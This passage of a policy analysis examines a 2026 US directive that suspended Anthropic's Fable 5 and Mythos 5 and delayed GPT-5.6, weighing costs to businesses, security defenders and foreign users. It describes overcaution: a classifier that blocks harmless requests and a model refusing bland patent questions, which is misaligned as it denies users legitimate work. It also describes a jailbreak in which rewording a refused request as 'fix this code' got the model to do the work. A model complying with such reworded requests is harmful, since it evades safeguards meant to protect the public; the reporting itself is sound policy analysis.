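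Still, a company that loses a working model has to do work that a company waiting for a new one avoids. Its programmers have written prompts and tests around that model's behavior, and they have to recheck them with the replacement. In *The Government Just Told OpenAI to Slow GPT-5.6 Down*, a developer who runs such systems recalls Fable 5 vanishing mid-session. The developer learned from a notice that an older model had taken over, before seeing any news. The developer first wondered, as an engineer on call would, what had broken, what the fallback was, and how much work depended on the missing model.

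The same essay advises developers to keep the choice of model in a single setting, to rehearse switching suppliers, and to have at least one open-weight model tested and ready, because nobody can withdraw it. Steptoe likewise warned lawyers against letting anything critical depend on one tool. These precautions cost money even when nothing goes wrong. They may be the most lasting expense of the June shutdown, although a careful company would want most of them anyway to guard against ordinary outages.

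The directive also created legal work. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a briefing for clients, advised both developers and their customers to consider whether they needed internal controls to establish their AI users' nationalities. A company that had built Fable into a tool for its whole staff could not have determined their nationalities from its software logs.

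### Waiting without a date

OpenAI gave customers less than two days' notice that GPT-5.6 would become generally available on 9 July. Until then it had promised a wide release only "in the coming weeks". The developer argues in the essay that a late launch is harder to manage than a recall, because engineers see an error when a live model disappears but nothing in their systems changes when a launch slips. They may notice only later that their plans assumed a model they did not have.

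Anthropic's customers had even less information. On 18 June a forecaster at FutureSearch, a company that makes AI-assisted predictions, estimated that Fable 5 would most likely return around 22 July, with an 80% range from late June to the end of January 2027 (*How the Claude Fable Ban Shifts the Anthropic IPO and Valuation Forecast*, 2026). Customers who rebuilt a product around another model would have wasted the work if Fable came back within a fortnight, while those who waited would have lost half a year if it remained unavailable until winter. Fable returned on 1 July, near the early end of the range, but many customers would have had to decide before then, so the shutdown's length of 19 days understates the harm to them.

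Large companies made this complaint too. More than 100 technology and security executives, from firms including Adobe, Zoom and Google, wrote to Lutnick and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross on 14 June to ask them to lift the ban. One reason they gave was that the ban had "created market uncertainty", according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic's AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026).

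Gizmodo predicted that AI developers would also hesitate, for fear of crossing an undefined line. There is little sign that the June events made them hesitate for long. Anthropic launched another model, Opus 5, on 24 July, about three weeks after Fable's return.

### A head start for approved companies

About 20 organisations could use GPT-5.6 during the preview. Steptoe noted that the list was not public and that organisations could not apply to join it. The developer's essay argues that whoever draws up such a list decides which American companies get to build on the best model months before their rivals.

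The head start in this case was only 13 days, but Executive Order 14409 does not limit how long trusted partners may have exclusive access to a covered model, so a longer one is possible. The value of a head start also varies widely between businesses. A company that sells programming tools could adapt its product during the preview and have it ready on the day of general release, when its competitors were only starting their tests. A retailer that uses the model to summarise customer complaints would gain almost no advantage over other retailers.

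Small companies have the most reason to worry, because officials who check customers one at a time will find it easier to approve a large bank than a startup with six employees and no compliance department. A large company can also hire people to seek access. Jordan Rae Kelly, who heads cybersecurity for the Americas at the consultancy FTI, told Bloomberg Government that companies "thinking smartly" would try to get as much access as they could.

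Developers gave selected customers early access long before the government became involved, and Anthropic itself chose the first members of Project Glasswing. A company left out of a commercial preview can offer to pay more, commit to a bigger contract or go to a competing developer. A company left out of a government-supervised release has no comparable way to persuade officials, and if they supervise every leading developer, it cannot avoid them by switching to another. Companies that have seen the unpublished rules also have an advantage over those that have not.

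### Pleasing officials instead of customers

Neil Chilson, a former acting chief technologist at the Federal Trade Commission, is head of AI policy at the Abundance Institute, a nonprofit that promotes technological innovation. He told Bloomberg Government that in the regulatory gap the June directive exposed, developers must "perform for decision makers" and hope to be approved. He said they will put time and money into "competing for political favors" rather than competing to build better tools.

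The argument depends on how officials decide. If they use a published test, a developer does best to build a model that passes. If the standard is vague or can change after a phone call, a developer gains more from good relations in Washington than from engineering. In June the standard was vague, and both developers spent a good deal of effort in Washington. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic sent senior technical staff there on the weekend after the shutdown. Anthropic later promised the government computing power for joint research, and it can't sell the capacity it sets aside.

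Fable's new classifier is a more direct example of the conflict Chilson described. Anthropic maintained that the method in the Amazon report had exposed only routine defensive work, yet it accepted more refusals of harmless requests to block that method. If Anthropic was right about the method, it made its product worse for customers to fix something that was not dangerous. Steptoe's columnist, who had already seen Fable balk at bland patent questions because the patents covered pharmaceutical products, found it "even touchier" after its return. Officials would answer that they had closed a real gap.

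A lawyer who spoke to Bloomberg Government anonymously expected the opposite reaction from developers. The lawyer asked why the next developer would cooperate if Anthropic had cooperated with official testing and still lost its models overnight. So far, developers have reacted as Chilson expected. Anthropic offered officials more access after the shutdown than before, and OpenAI let them decide who could join its preview.

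### Companies that accepted or welcomed review

Very few of the companies wanted the government to stay out entirely. OpenAI said it was working with the administration on a procedure for future releases. Anthropic began working with Amazon, Microsoft and Google to draft a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks, so that developers and officials would have an agreed basis for deciding when to act.

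Josh Kamdjou, who founded the email security company Sublime Security, did not think the government needed to restrict Mythos yet. He told Bloomberg Government that there was a "huge delta" between understanding a vulnerability and carrying out an attack with it. But he expected that models might one day seriously harm American companies, and said he did not know where the boundaries should be.

Some technology investors went further and applauded the administration. In *The VCs Who Screamed That Biden Would Kill Powerful AI Models*, Masnick (2026), who edits the technology blog Techdirt, accused President Trump's supporters in Silicon Valley of inconsistency. He pointed out that they had accused the previous administration of wanting to shut down advanced AI, and were now cheering an administration that had done it. Their support also means that the industry was not unanimous in its objections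 in June.

### What the restrictions cost

Customers could still use older AI models during both restrictions. Anthropic kept Opus 4.8 and its other older models available. OpenAI's customers still had GPT-5.5, which Codersera's *GPT-5.6* (2026) dates to 23 April, so their newest model was about two months old when the preview began.

They therefore missed the difference between two successive models. OpenAI described Terra, the middle model of the new family, as roughly equal to GPT-5.5 at half the price. A customer who was satisfied with GPT-5.5 paid the old price for another 13 days but lost no capability. Sol, the strongest of the three, offered a real improvement. Altman told CNBC that Sol was 54% more efficient in its use of tokens (the fragments of text by which developers charge) on programming tasks that it carries out largely by itself (Quartz, 2026).

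Spending data suggests that most businesses did not badly need Fable 5. Ramp, which provides corporate cards and expense software, tracks what American companies buy from AI developers. Its *Cracks in the AI Thesis* reports that in the month after Fable's return, the model accounted for only 6% of the tokens businesses bought from Anthropic and 11.4% of what they spent there. Sol made up 25% of OpenAI's tokens and 23% of spending. Fable cost $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, compared with $5 and $30 for Sol, and Ramp concluded that most businesses did not think the extra performance was worth the price. Fortune (2026) reported that Fable's share of spending had stalled by late August.

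These figures are an imperfect measure of harm. Ramp's sample for the Fable data leans towards technology companies, so use across the whole economy was probably lower still. On the other hand, the shutdown may have discouraged some customers from relying on Fable, and the stricter classifier may have put off others. Fortune (2026) reported in September that the top 1% of spenders bring in about 80% of the revenue that OpenAI and Anthropic earn from businesses. A few hundred companies with large teams of programmers could therefore have lost a lot without the average showing it, even if the typical customer noticed nothing.

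In July, the month after the shutdown, the share of American businesses in Ramp's index that paid for Anthropic's products still rose by 1.1 percentage points to 43.5%, while OpenAI's share rose by 0.23 points to 39.7%.

There is less evidence on the developers' own losses. OpenAI's annualised revenue grew by 35% during the third quarter, to over $40 billion, and a news report quoted on Simon Willison's weblog attributed much of the growth to the July launch of GPT-5.6. A rough upper estimate of OpenAI's loss from the wait is $370 million, less than 1% of its annualised revenue. This assumes that the launch caused all of the growth, about $10.4 billion a year, and that an unrestricted launch would have brought all of it forward by 13 days (13/365 of $10.4 billion). The true figure must be lower, because other things contributed to the growth and OpenAI had planned to stagger the release anyway.

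Anthropic's main fear was that the shutdown would frighten investors. Earlier in June the company had filed confidentially to go public, and the day after the directive Fortune (2026) suggested that investors might now doubt its ability to stay at the front of the field. FutureSearch's median forecast of Anthropic's annualised revenue in May 2027 stayed at $93 billion after the shutdown, partly because the company's popular programming tool, Claude Code, ran on models the directive did not cover. But the estimated chance that Anthropic would go public by late May 2027 fell from about 88% to 78%, and the low end of the range for its market value fell from $750 billion to $627 billion. After the controls ended, FutureSearch judged that half to three-quarters of this damage had been reversed. Anthropic priced its shares on 18 November, about four weeks earlier than FutureSearch had forecast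 during the shutdown.

Anthropic warns in its prospectus that similar government actions could happen again and cause "significant reputational harm", according to a Reuters report carried by Business Standard, *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026). The company also mentions possible "material revenue losses", but ties these to the president's order that federal agencies stop using its models and to the Pentagon's supply-chain designation, both of which came before this episode. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, noted that the company's growth slowed in the third quarter. Ramp's data on prices offers a more likely explanation for the slowdown than the episode does, since Fable was available again for all but the first hours of that quarter.

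### Why studies of programmers overstate the cost

Several researchers measured in 2026 how much AI adds to programmers' output, and their results might be used to estimate what developers lose when a model's release is delayed. Demirer, Musolff and Yang, whose work MIT Sloan described in *AI boosts worker productivity* (2026), found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but releases of finished software by only 30%. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a company that had ordered them to double their output with AI. The number of code changes each developer proposed doubled, and the share that colleagues later reversed did not rise.

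Both studies measure the effect of using AI, or of using much more of it. A customer waiting for GPT-5.6 was already using GPT-5.5 and kept most of that benefit. During the wait, the customer missed only the additional gain from the newer model. Neither study measured that gain, which is surely much smaller.

The gap between 180% and 30% is also relevant because writing code is only part of producing software. People still have to decide what to build, review the changes and test the result. When those steps take up most of the time, a model that writes code faster does little to bring the release forward. A benchmark showing that a new model is much better at programming is therefore a poor measure of how much a customer loses by getting it two weeks late.

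### An illustrative ten-person company

A hypothetical company, with assumed dollar amounts, illustrates how the two kinds of restriction differ. It employs ten programmers who each cost $800 per working day, or $8,000 in total. It also earns $8,000 per calendar day from a product that sends customers' requests to an AI model.

In the first case, the company waits for a new model from 26 June to 9 July, which is nine working days, counting public holidays. The team costs $72,000 over that time. If the new model would have made the programmers 3% more productive than the old one, the company loses 3% of $72,000, or $2,160. The 3% is a guess, a tenth of the 30% that Demirer and colleagues found for AI as a whole. The loss would be $7,200 with a gain of 10%, and $21,600 even if the new model added the full 30% by itself.

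Suppose the company has built its product on a model that becomes unavailable on the evening of 12 June and returns on 1 July. The programmers work without it for 12 working days, which costs 3% of $96,000, or $2,880. The company also has to move the product to an older model. If it has rehearsed the move, this takes one person one day, at $800. Otherwise it might take two people three days, at $4,800, and the company might have to refund three days of revenue, or $24,000, while the product is down.

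| | Waits 13 days for a new model | Loses a model in use, has a tested fallback | Loses a model in use, has no fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower productivity (3%) | $2,160 | $2,880 | $2,880 |
| Work to switch models | $0 | $800 | $4,800 |
| Refunds to customers | $0 | $0 | $24,000 |
| Total | $2,160 | $3,680 | $31,680 |

The waiting company's loss depends almost entirely on how much better the new model is. Raising the gain from 3% to 10% more than triples that loss, but adds only about a fifth to the loss of the company without a fallback. That company's loss depends mostly on how long its product is down and whether its customers come back. If a single customer with a $100,000 contract leaves for good, the other numbers in the table hardly matter.

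Fable 5 had been available for only three days, so few companies can have been in the position described in the last column. Many more would be in that position after a directive against a model that businesses had used for a year.

The waiting company's losses would also add up if every release were delayed in the same way. With four new models a year, each 3% better than the last and each 13 days late, the company would lose about $8,600 a year, or 0.4% of what it spends on programmers. This is a small cost for one company, but not for an industry that employs millions of programmers. OpenAI's objection to a "long-term default" is therefore stronger than a complaint about one preview would be.

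### Delays that companies choose themselves

Defenders of supervised releases can reply that developers also hold back models, often for longer. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April but didn't offer ordinary customers a model of that class until it launched Fable 5 on 9 June. Anthropic chose that wait of at least 40 days, which was longer than the two government restrictions combined. Bove (2026) remarked in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that the government mirrored Anthropic's own strategy when it let Mythos 5 return to selected organisations first.

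In another example, OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but shelved it because it fell short of company standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*, 2026). Customers still got the smaller GPT-6.1 Terra on time, on 26 October, according to OpenAI's release notes. A later version of the strongest model, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November, according to Mowshowitz's *AI #195*.

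A fortnight's wait harms a customer equally, whoever ordered it. If 13 days without GPT-5.6 seriously harmed American business, the weeks without GPT-6.1 Astra presumably did too, and OpenAI judged that harm worth accepting for safety. The reply is therefore a good answer to claims that any short delay is ruinous.

It works less well against the complaint about who decides. A developer that delays a model loses sales, so it has a strong reason to keep the delay short and restrict as little as possible. Officials lose no revenue from a delay, but they would take much of the blame for an attack carried out with a model they had approved. They are likely to prefer more delay than a developer would, and perhaps more than is good for the public. Developers have the opposite bias, because much of the damage from an attack would fall on people who are not their customers.

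A delay by one company also leaves its competitors' models on the market. Anyone disappointed by OpenAI in October could turn to Anthropic. But from 26 June until Fable returned on 1 July, ordinary customers could not get the newest models of either company.

The government caused only part of the 13-day wait for GPT-5.6. OpenAI had already planned to start with a limited group, so some customers would have waited for part of that time anyway. Anthropic had no such plan for Fable 5, which was already on sale, so all 19 days of that shutdown resulted from the directive.

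## Objections from cybersecurity professionals

Cybersecurity professionals complained that the government was making attacks easier with measures it justified as preventing them, while business customers complained mostly about lost time and money. The security professionals were objecting to the shutdown of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, since the GPT-5.6 preview had not yet begun. Edgard Capdevielle, chief executive of the security company Nozomi Networks, told SC Media that attackers probably already had frontier models or something nearly as good, and that only defenders were "bound by policy".

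### The open letter of 14 June

On 14 June, two days after the shutdown, Alex Stamos published an open letter to Lutnick and Cairncross. Stamos used to run security at Facebook and Yahoo and is chief product officer of Corridor, an AI security startup. The letter's signatories asked the government to lift the controls on both models and commit to an "open, scientific and transparent process" for assessing AI risks, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Cybersecurity Experts Urge US to Lift Ban on Anthropic's Frontier AI Models*.

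Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* counted just over 40 signatures on Sunday evening. Nusca (2026), in *U.S. cybersecurity leaders to White House*, reported more than 125 by Tuesday morning, and the total eventually reached nearly 150. The 126 signatories SC Media counted included at least 26 current or former heads of corporate security and 21 chief executives. The best known included the cryptographer Bruce Schneier, the internet pioneer Paul Vixie and Vinh Nguyen, formerly the NSA's chief responsible AI officer.

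Many signatories had a commercial interest in the outcome. Stamos's company and others, such as Sophos and Veracode, sell security products that better models could improve. Nvidia and Google, which both had employees on the list, were among the companies with access to Mythos. But Google also sells models that compete with Anthropic's, so it stood to gain something from the shutdown.

The table sets out the signatories' main claims, from premise to conclusion, and what each one rests on.

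| Claim | What it rests on |
|---|---|
| AI has found bugs and written working exploits at "superhuman levels" since last year | Evidence, mostly from professional experience |
| Mythos-class models are "quite good" at this but "not uniquely good" | Judgement; Stamos himself called Mythos probably the best model for finding bugs |
| Amazon's method only got Fable to do secure code review | Private knowledge of Amazon's unpublished paper |
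| GPT-5.5, Opus, Sonnet and the Chinese model Kimi 2.7 can do the same | Part evidence, since anyone can test those models, and part private knowledge of what Amazon asked |
| Fable's safeguards were so strict that security workers joked about them on launch day | Evidence from users |
| Chinese open-weight models are only months behind, and Beijing probably has better ones in private | Evidence for the first half, judgement for the second |
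| The directive took the best models from defenders "without any real risk to justify it" | Judgement, which depends on the claims about Amazon's method |

Almost none of the signatories had seen Amazon's paper. Katie Moussouris, founder of the consultancy Luta Security, wrote that she appeared to be the only outside expert who had read it. Stamos had spoken to technical staff involved in the dispute, according to Axios. The number of signatories therefore shows how widely the profession shared the worry, but adds little evidence about what Amazon found.

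The phrase "secure code review" also understated what Fable had done. Stamos told Axios that officials seemed alarmed that Fable could write a proof of concept, which is code that demonstrates a flaw. Anthropic later confirmed that Fable had done this in one case. It also reported that all eight other models it tested could produce the same demonstration, which supported the signatories' comparison.

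The signatories accepted that regulation might eventually be necessary and set four conditions for it:

- Regulators should base the rules on scientific evaluations, with input from industry and academia.
- They should make the rules through a democratic process.
- They should enforce the rules transparently and fairly, and give developers enough time to fix a problem.
- They should use the rules only as far as the safety of the American public requires.

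The June directive met neither of the first two conditions, because officials published no evaluation and made no general rule. Whether it met the third is disputed, since presidential adviser David Sacks says officials first asked Anthropic to fix the jailbreak. In an interview with Hendrix (2026), *Alex Stamos on Why the US Should Lift Its Fable and Mythos*, Stamos said that when regulators ground a Boeing aircraft, Boeing knows the reason and what it must do to fly again, but that Anthropic knew neither about the shutdown.

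Stamos doubts that regulating the underlying models will achieve much while open-weight models are available. He would first regulate consumer products such as addictive chatbots. If the government does set cybersecurity rules for models, he wants them to cover only the ability to produce complete, working chains of exploits.

### Why defenders need to demonstrate flaws

Security workers regard a proof of concept as ordinary work, as an example from a library website shows. Suppose members see their loans on a page whose address ends in their card number. A member with card 1041 changes the last digit to 2 and sees another member's loans, because the programmer forgot to check that the logged-in user owns the card.

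A reviewer who notices the missing check has judged the code insecure. To confirm the flaw, the reviewer creates two dummy accounts, logs in to the first and requests the second one's loans. If the page appears, the flaw is real. The reviewer needs the same test to know whether a repair worked, and can save the steps as a short script to run again afterward, when the site should refuse the request.

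The script is also a small proof of concept. Someone who ran it on the live site for every card number could copy the whole town's borrowing records. The two uses need almost the same code. They differ in whose accounts they open and whether the library agreed to it, and an AI model asked to write the script usually can't verify either.

However, a proof of concept for one flaw is far less than a complete attack on a well-defended target. Stamos told Hendrix that Mythos could search a program as large as the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, for hours and then write full exploit chains. He said Amazon did not claim to have got Fable to do that.

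### Moussouris's argument against a fix

Moussouris read the paper because Anthropic asked for her opinion. She told The Atlantic that the company was not paying her (*The White House Is Ratcheting Up Its War Against Anthropic*). Her long record in the field includes work on the Pentagon's first programme to reward outsiders for reporting flaws, and she sits on a technical advisory committee of the Commerce Department, which issued the directive. Her company helps clients manage vulnerabilities, so she has a professional interest in how many flaws AI uncovers.

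She described the experiment in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*. Amazon's researchers gave Fable 5, Mythos and Opus open-source programs with publicly known flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. When they asked the models to "review the code for security issues", Fable refused, but it complied when asked to "fix this code". The researchers then took several manual steps to turn the output into scripts for testing the patches. She told the Washington Examiner that the paper discussed no new flaws in real software (*Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses*, 2026).

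Moussouris argued that this behaviour "cannot meaningfully be fixed" because removing it would make the model worse at defence. A model has to notice the missing check to repair the library page, so a filter that stops it from noticing also prevents the repair. If a filter stops the model from writing the script, the programmer can't easily confirm that the repair worked.

She went too far in adding that this was "not a guardrail bypass". Fable refused a direct request, then did much the same work when the researchers reworded it, which is a bypass in the ordinary sense. Kahn (2026) pointed out in *‘Fix this code’* that an attacker could use the same process to find flaws. Her stronger point is that defenders need the ability so often that blocking it would do more harm than good.

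Moussouris also drew on experience with earlier export controls. In 2013 the Wassenaar Arrangement, under which dozens of countries coordinate controls on arms and dual-use technology, added "intrusion software" to its lists. The wording was so broad that it covered much of the information defenders share when they report a flaw or respond to an attack. Moussouris served on the American expert group that spent years negotiating exemptions for defensive work. The United States treated strong encryption as a munition in the 1990s, and she blames those controls for the weak encryption that browsers and websites used at the time.

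Moussouris's prediction about Fable came partly true. Anthropic's new classifier stopped Amazon's technique, so some kind of fix was possible, but it also blocked more harmless requests. Anthropic did not publish how many. In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, she wrote that blocking these requests was exactly the harm she had warned of. She thought it would fall hardest on the organisations that need AI's help most, since most of them will never qualify for Mythos. She wanted Anthropic to drop only the safeguards most likely to obstruct defenders and those that use a lot of computing power.

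How much a false alarm hinders a user depends on the task. When Fable's classifier intervenes, Opus 4.8 answers instead, and Anthropic says that model could identify every vulnerability in Amazon's report. A programmer repairing something as simple as the library page would lose little, but someone working on complicated code would lose more, because Fable, the newer model, may be noticeably better at it.

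### What Mythos users lost

Camille Stewart Gloster, a deputy national cyber director under President Biden who now runs an advisory firm, told Bloomberg Government that companies with access to Mythos had been using it to find vulnerabilities, try out defensive procedures and learn what frontier models could do in security work. She said the shutdown cut this work short when defenders had only limited time to prepare before attackers made full use of similar models. She also warned that a blunt restriction could slow patching, split teams that include foreign staff and push people towards workarounds that are harder to monitor.

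Parts of the government also lost access. Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (2026) cited two anonymous people familiar with the matter, one of whom said some NSA analysts had been told they would lose the model. A US official told The Economist's defence editor that those affected included the agency's red teams, which attack its own networks with permission to find weaknesses. The red teams had access to Mythos through Project Glasswing. The NSA may still have been able to use earlier versions under other arrangements.

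If these accounts are accurate, the directive hindered the hardening of government networks, because red teams do part of that work and had just lost their newest tool. An official had told Axios that this hardening was a reason for the directive.

The same episode also supports the security case. Senator Mark Warner said the NSA's director had told him that Mythos broke into almost all of the agency's classified systems within hours. The official said Warner had misunderstood and that the work was a test of internal networks. Even so, a model useful for testing the NSA's networks would also be useful to a foreign intelligence service.

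Fable's users lost less because it had been available for only three days. Stamos had thought it promising for automating attack detection and the work of security operations centres. Neither he nor Gloster estimated how many repairs the shutdown delayed.

### Fears of a chilling effect

Security specialists told Axios that developers might respond to the directive by removing abilities that defenders already relied on. A developer can't easily prove that its model will never help an attacker, but it can make the model refuse more often. If the government orders a shutdown when a model helps an attacker but does nothing when it refuses a defender, refusing is the safer choice for the developer. Stamos said officials had set a precedent "that American models can't do defensive security research".

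Fable's new classifier supports this fear, because it was added under direct government pressure and made the model refuse more defensive work. Moussouris wrote in July that every American model was now under pressure to follow. Developers have not stopped building models for security work, though, and OpenAI later produced the specialist GPT-5.6-Cyber. More likely, ordinary users will get more refusals while vetted professionals keep the full abilities, which would hurt the small organisations Moussouris was worried about.

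Another fear, shared by the anonymous lawyer who spoke to Bloomberg Government, was that developers would stop sharing test results with the government. So far Anthropic has instead promised officials more access and opened a programme for outside researchers to report jailbreaks. But it did so after losing its models, and a developer without that pressure might be less forthcoming.

Outside researchers who look for jailbreaks may also become more reluctant to report minor problems with models they depend on. Amazon reported its finding to Anthropic, as a careful researcher should, but the finding also reached the White House, and every customer lost the model. In *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026), an Amazon engineer says colleagues joked that their company had "snitched".

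### Disagreement within the profession

Some of the letter's critics also opposed the directive. Davi Ottenheimer, a veteran of the field, accused some signatories of playing down Mythos abilities they had earlier described as a threat. Zack Korman, a co-founder of the AI security startup Embroidery, said the letter's statements "contradict each other", SC Media reported. He also noted that Project Glasswing was exclusive, so most defenders could not use Mythos's hacking abilities even if the government lifted the controls.

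Korman had a point. If Fable could do nothing in security that GPT-5.5 could not, defenders lost little when it became unavailable, but if it was much better, officials had more reason to worry about a way around its safeguards. The signatories can partly answer this by distinguishing between tasks, since older models might match Fable on the small pieces of code that Amazon used and still be worse at building a large defensive system. But the claim that the government had taken "the best models away from defenders" was true mainly of Mythos, which only about 200 organisations had.

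William Wright, chief executive of Closed Door Security, did not sign. He told Infosecurity Magazine that the government's reaction suggested the worries about jailbreaks were real, but that cutting off access abruptly created chaos. Danny Jenkins of the security company ThreatLocker thought officials should concentrate on strengthening computer systems instead of policing models. He told Herrera and Nolan that he had used a weaker Claude model to "completely ransomware a machine" in a demonstration. The demonstration supports his view that restricting Fable and Mythos would not stop attackers, but it could equally support stricter safeguards on the weaker models.

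Josh Kamdjou of Sublime Security opposed restricting Mythos for now but thought limits might be needed later. He based his objection on the gap between understanding a flaw and completing an attack, but that gap is shrinking. Kahn noted that Mythos was the first model to complete both of the simulated networks that the UK's AI Security Institute uses to test hacking ability.

### How officials answered

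Officials responded mostly through remarks to reporters. A White House official told Axios (*They screwed us*, 2026) that the administration's priority was innovation "but our hands were tied". A White House spokesperson told The Atlantic that the jailbreak "was very serious" and that the details were classified, so outside experts could not check whether the government knew of something worse than what Moussouris had read.

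Some of the response was personal. Axios reported that the administration viewed Moussouris as a "radical Democrat" and held Chris Krebs's praise of her against her. Krebs led the government's civilian cybersecurity agency until President Trump fired him in 2020 for contradicting claims of election fraud. Neither point affects whether she described the paper correctly. A fairer objection would have been that Anthropic had chosen the only outside reviewer.

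The signatories focused on what Amazon's prompts had produced, which was modest, while officials considered what the model might do if someone found a better way past its safeguards. According to CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat*, officials reasoned that if American researchers could get past the safeguards within days, foreign adversaries could too.

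The government's testers may have been less alarmed than Kessler's testimony about an official risk assessment implied. Anthropic wrote on 30 June that researchers at CAISI, which carries out such assessments, had tested the original and new safeguards and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". CAISI may have changed its mind during June, or officials may have weighed its findings against unpublished intelligence.

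On 16 June Stamos told Hendrix that he believed Anthropic had already adjusted its classifier, and he advised officials to call that a victory and lift the controls. Lutnick lifted them two weeks later, after Anthropic had trained the new classifier. This let the government back down without conceding that the risk had never been real.

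## Objections from foreign workers, foreign customers and allied governments

The June directive restricted access by nationality, so it affected foreign staff at American companies as well as customers abroad. Foreign staff objected that it treated them all as security risks. Foreign customers and allied governments worried more about the precedent, because Washington had shown that it could end their access to an American model in one evening. In September the British government gained a more specific reason to object, when the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from British government testers until American officials had finished with them.

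### How a nationality rule reaches inside a company

American export law already restricted what companies could share with foreign employees. A company needs a licence to give source code or technology to a foreign national in the United States if it would need one to send the same thing to that person's home country, according to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs*. An employer might therefore need a licence to share technology with an Iranian engineer but not with a Canadian colleague.

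The June directive removed that distinction. It required a licence for every destination and every foreign person, as Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* explains, so a British engineer in San Francisco was in the same position as a Chinese one. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter had named military intelligence users in China and Russia as the danger. A rule aimed at them could have covered far fewer people. (Whether export law reaches a model that customers use only over the internet is a separate dispute.)

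Such a rule affects security teams more than most, because many employ foreign nationals and hand work from one country to another through the day. A bank's analysts in New York, for example, might pass an investigation to London in the evening and to Singapore overnight. If Anthropic had been able to keep serving Americans, the New York analysts could have used Mythos 5, except for any on work visas, but the other two offices would have had to keep using an older model. The bank might well have given up on the new model altogether, since using two sets of tools in one investigation makes mistakes more likely.

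The rule also covers indirect use, and Greenberg Traurig warned that a company could breach it through a foreign employee, contractor or affiliate who never logs in to the model. For example, a contractor in Poland might file a bug report that an automated tool forwards to Fable 5 for sorting. The law firm advised clients to trace every internal tool and AI agent that could call the model, and to record when they cut each one off.

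Anthropic's foreign employees lost access to both models for two weeks. The exemption of 26 June covered them and the foreign staff of the listed organisations, but only for Mythos 5. Anthropic's foreign staff were therefore formally allowed to use the version without cybersecurity safeguards four days before the version that had them.

That exemption is a fairly strong argument against the original rule. Within two weeks, officials decided they could accept foreign staff whose employers they trusted, which suggests they could have checked employers from the start. Just Security still described "mixed messages" in the administration's actions about whether foreign employees can keep contributing to frontier AI at American companies. Foreign engineers with offers from San Francisco and Toronto now have one more reason to choose Toronto, though it is too early to say whether many have.

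### Access that can end overnight

Most foreign customers fared no worse than Americans in June, because Anthropic cut off both. Foreign customers fear a later directive, issued once developers can check nationality, that cuts them off while their American competitors keep their access.

Some foreign companies have a lot to lose. Anthropic announced that Tata Consultancy Services, an Indian firm, has agreed to provide Claude to 50,000 of its employees in 56 countries. The June directive did not cover older Claude models, but a directive covering all Claude models would cut off most of those employees at once. A foreign customer usually has to ask its own government to intervene, whereas an American customer can complain to a member of Congress.

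Foreign users of Mythos had already received worse treatment than American ones. On 2 June, the day President Trump signed the executive order, Anthropic announced that it was widening access to Mythos, partly to make amends with European organisations. The shutdown came ten days later, and the first organisations to get Mythos 5 back were US institutions. Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September, again only for American organisations. Anthropic said it was working with the government to add domestic and international partners as quickly as possible.

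Alex Stamos, who organised the security specialists' letter, told Hendrix that the directive had added political risk to using any American model. He cited Niels Provos, a former Google security engineer, who expected companies, especially outside the United States, to keep at least an open-weight model as a backup. On the day of the interview, the Chinese company Z.ai released an open-weight model, GLM 5.2, which Stamos said was only slightly behind Claude Opus 4.8 on many coding tasks. Customers can run it in an American or European data centre without depending on a Chinese supplier to keep it running.

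For most businesses, keeping a backup model makes more sense than switching away from an American one, and it is a much smaller step. Suppose a German company earns $10,000 a day from a product built on an American model, and estimates a 5% chance each year of losing that model for 19 days. Its expected loss is 0.05 × 19 × $10,000, or $9,500 a year. A tested backup that costs $5,000 a year is worth having if it prevents most of that loss. Abandoning the American model is not worthwhile if that model brings in even 1% more revenue than the alternative, because 1% is worth $36,500 a year. But a company with a working backup can later leave its American supplier with little difficulty. A ministry or a power grid operator may also be unwilling to accept even a 5% risk.

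American suppliers can offer only limited reassurance. In 2025 Microsoft promised European customers that it would go to court if any government ordered it to suspend their service. But a lawsuit doesn't restore access while the court deliberates, and Anthropic disabled its models within hours of receiving Lutnick's letter.

### What allied governments and companies did

Public reactions from allied countries were mostly warnings and plans. The State of AI's *US clears Anthropic to bring back Mythos 5* reports the Canadian prime minister's remarks. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an analysis by the London defence research institute RUSI, describes the other developments in the table.

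| Country or bloc | What happened | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Canada | Before the G7 summit in June, Prime Minister Mark Carney cited the shutdown as a warning about relying on American technology | Statement |
| France | President Emmanuel Macron met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, during the summit | Meeting |
| European Union | The Commission announced a Technological Sovereignty Package, with a proposed law to expand the infrastructure for frontier AI | Proposed policy |
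| United Kingdom | BAE Systems, Babcock, Thales UK and others announced that they would design a "fully sovereign frontier AI model" | Industry plan |
| Singapore | The national AI programme builds on Qwen, the open-weight models of the Chinese company Alibaba | Actual use of a Chinese model |

Little of this can be attributed to the directive. A package of European legislation and a consortium of defence companies both take months to prepare. Singapore did choose a Chinese model, Qwen, but nothing connects that choice to the events of June. Latam-GPT, a Latin American model that RUSI mentions in the same discussion, dates from February. The shutdown gave supporters of such projects a vivid new example, which may help them win money and votes later.

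European leaders met Trump, Amodei and other AI executives at the G7 summit. According to RUSI, they did not discuss the directive and the meeting produced nothing conclusive. RUSI also doubts that national models will bring real independence. A European developer would probably still train its model on American-designed chips, whose export Washington also controls.

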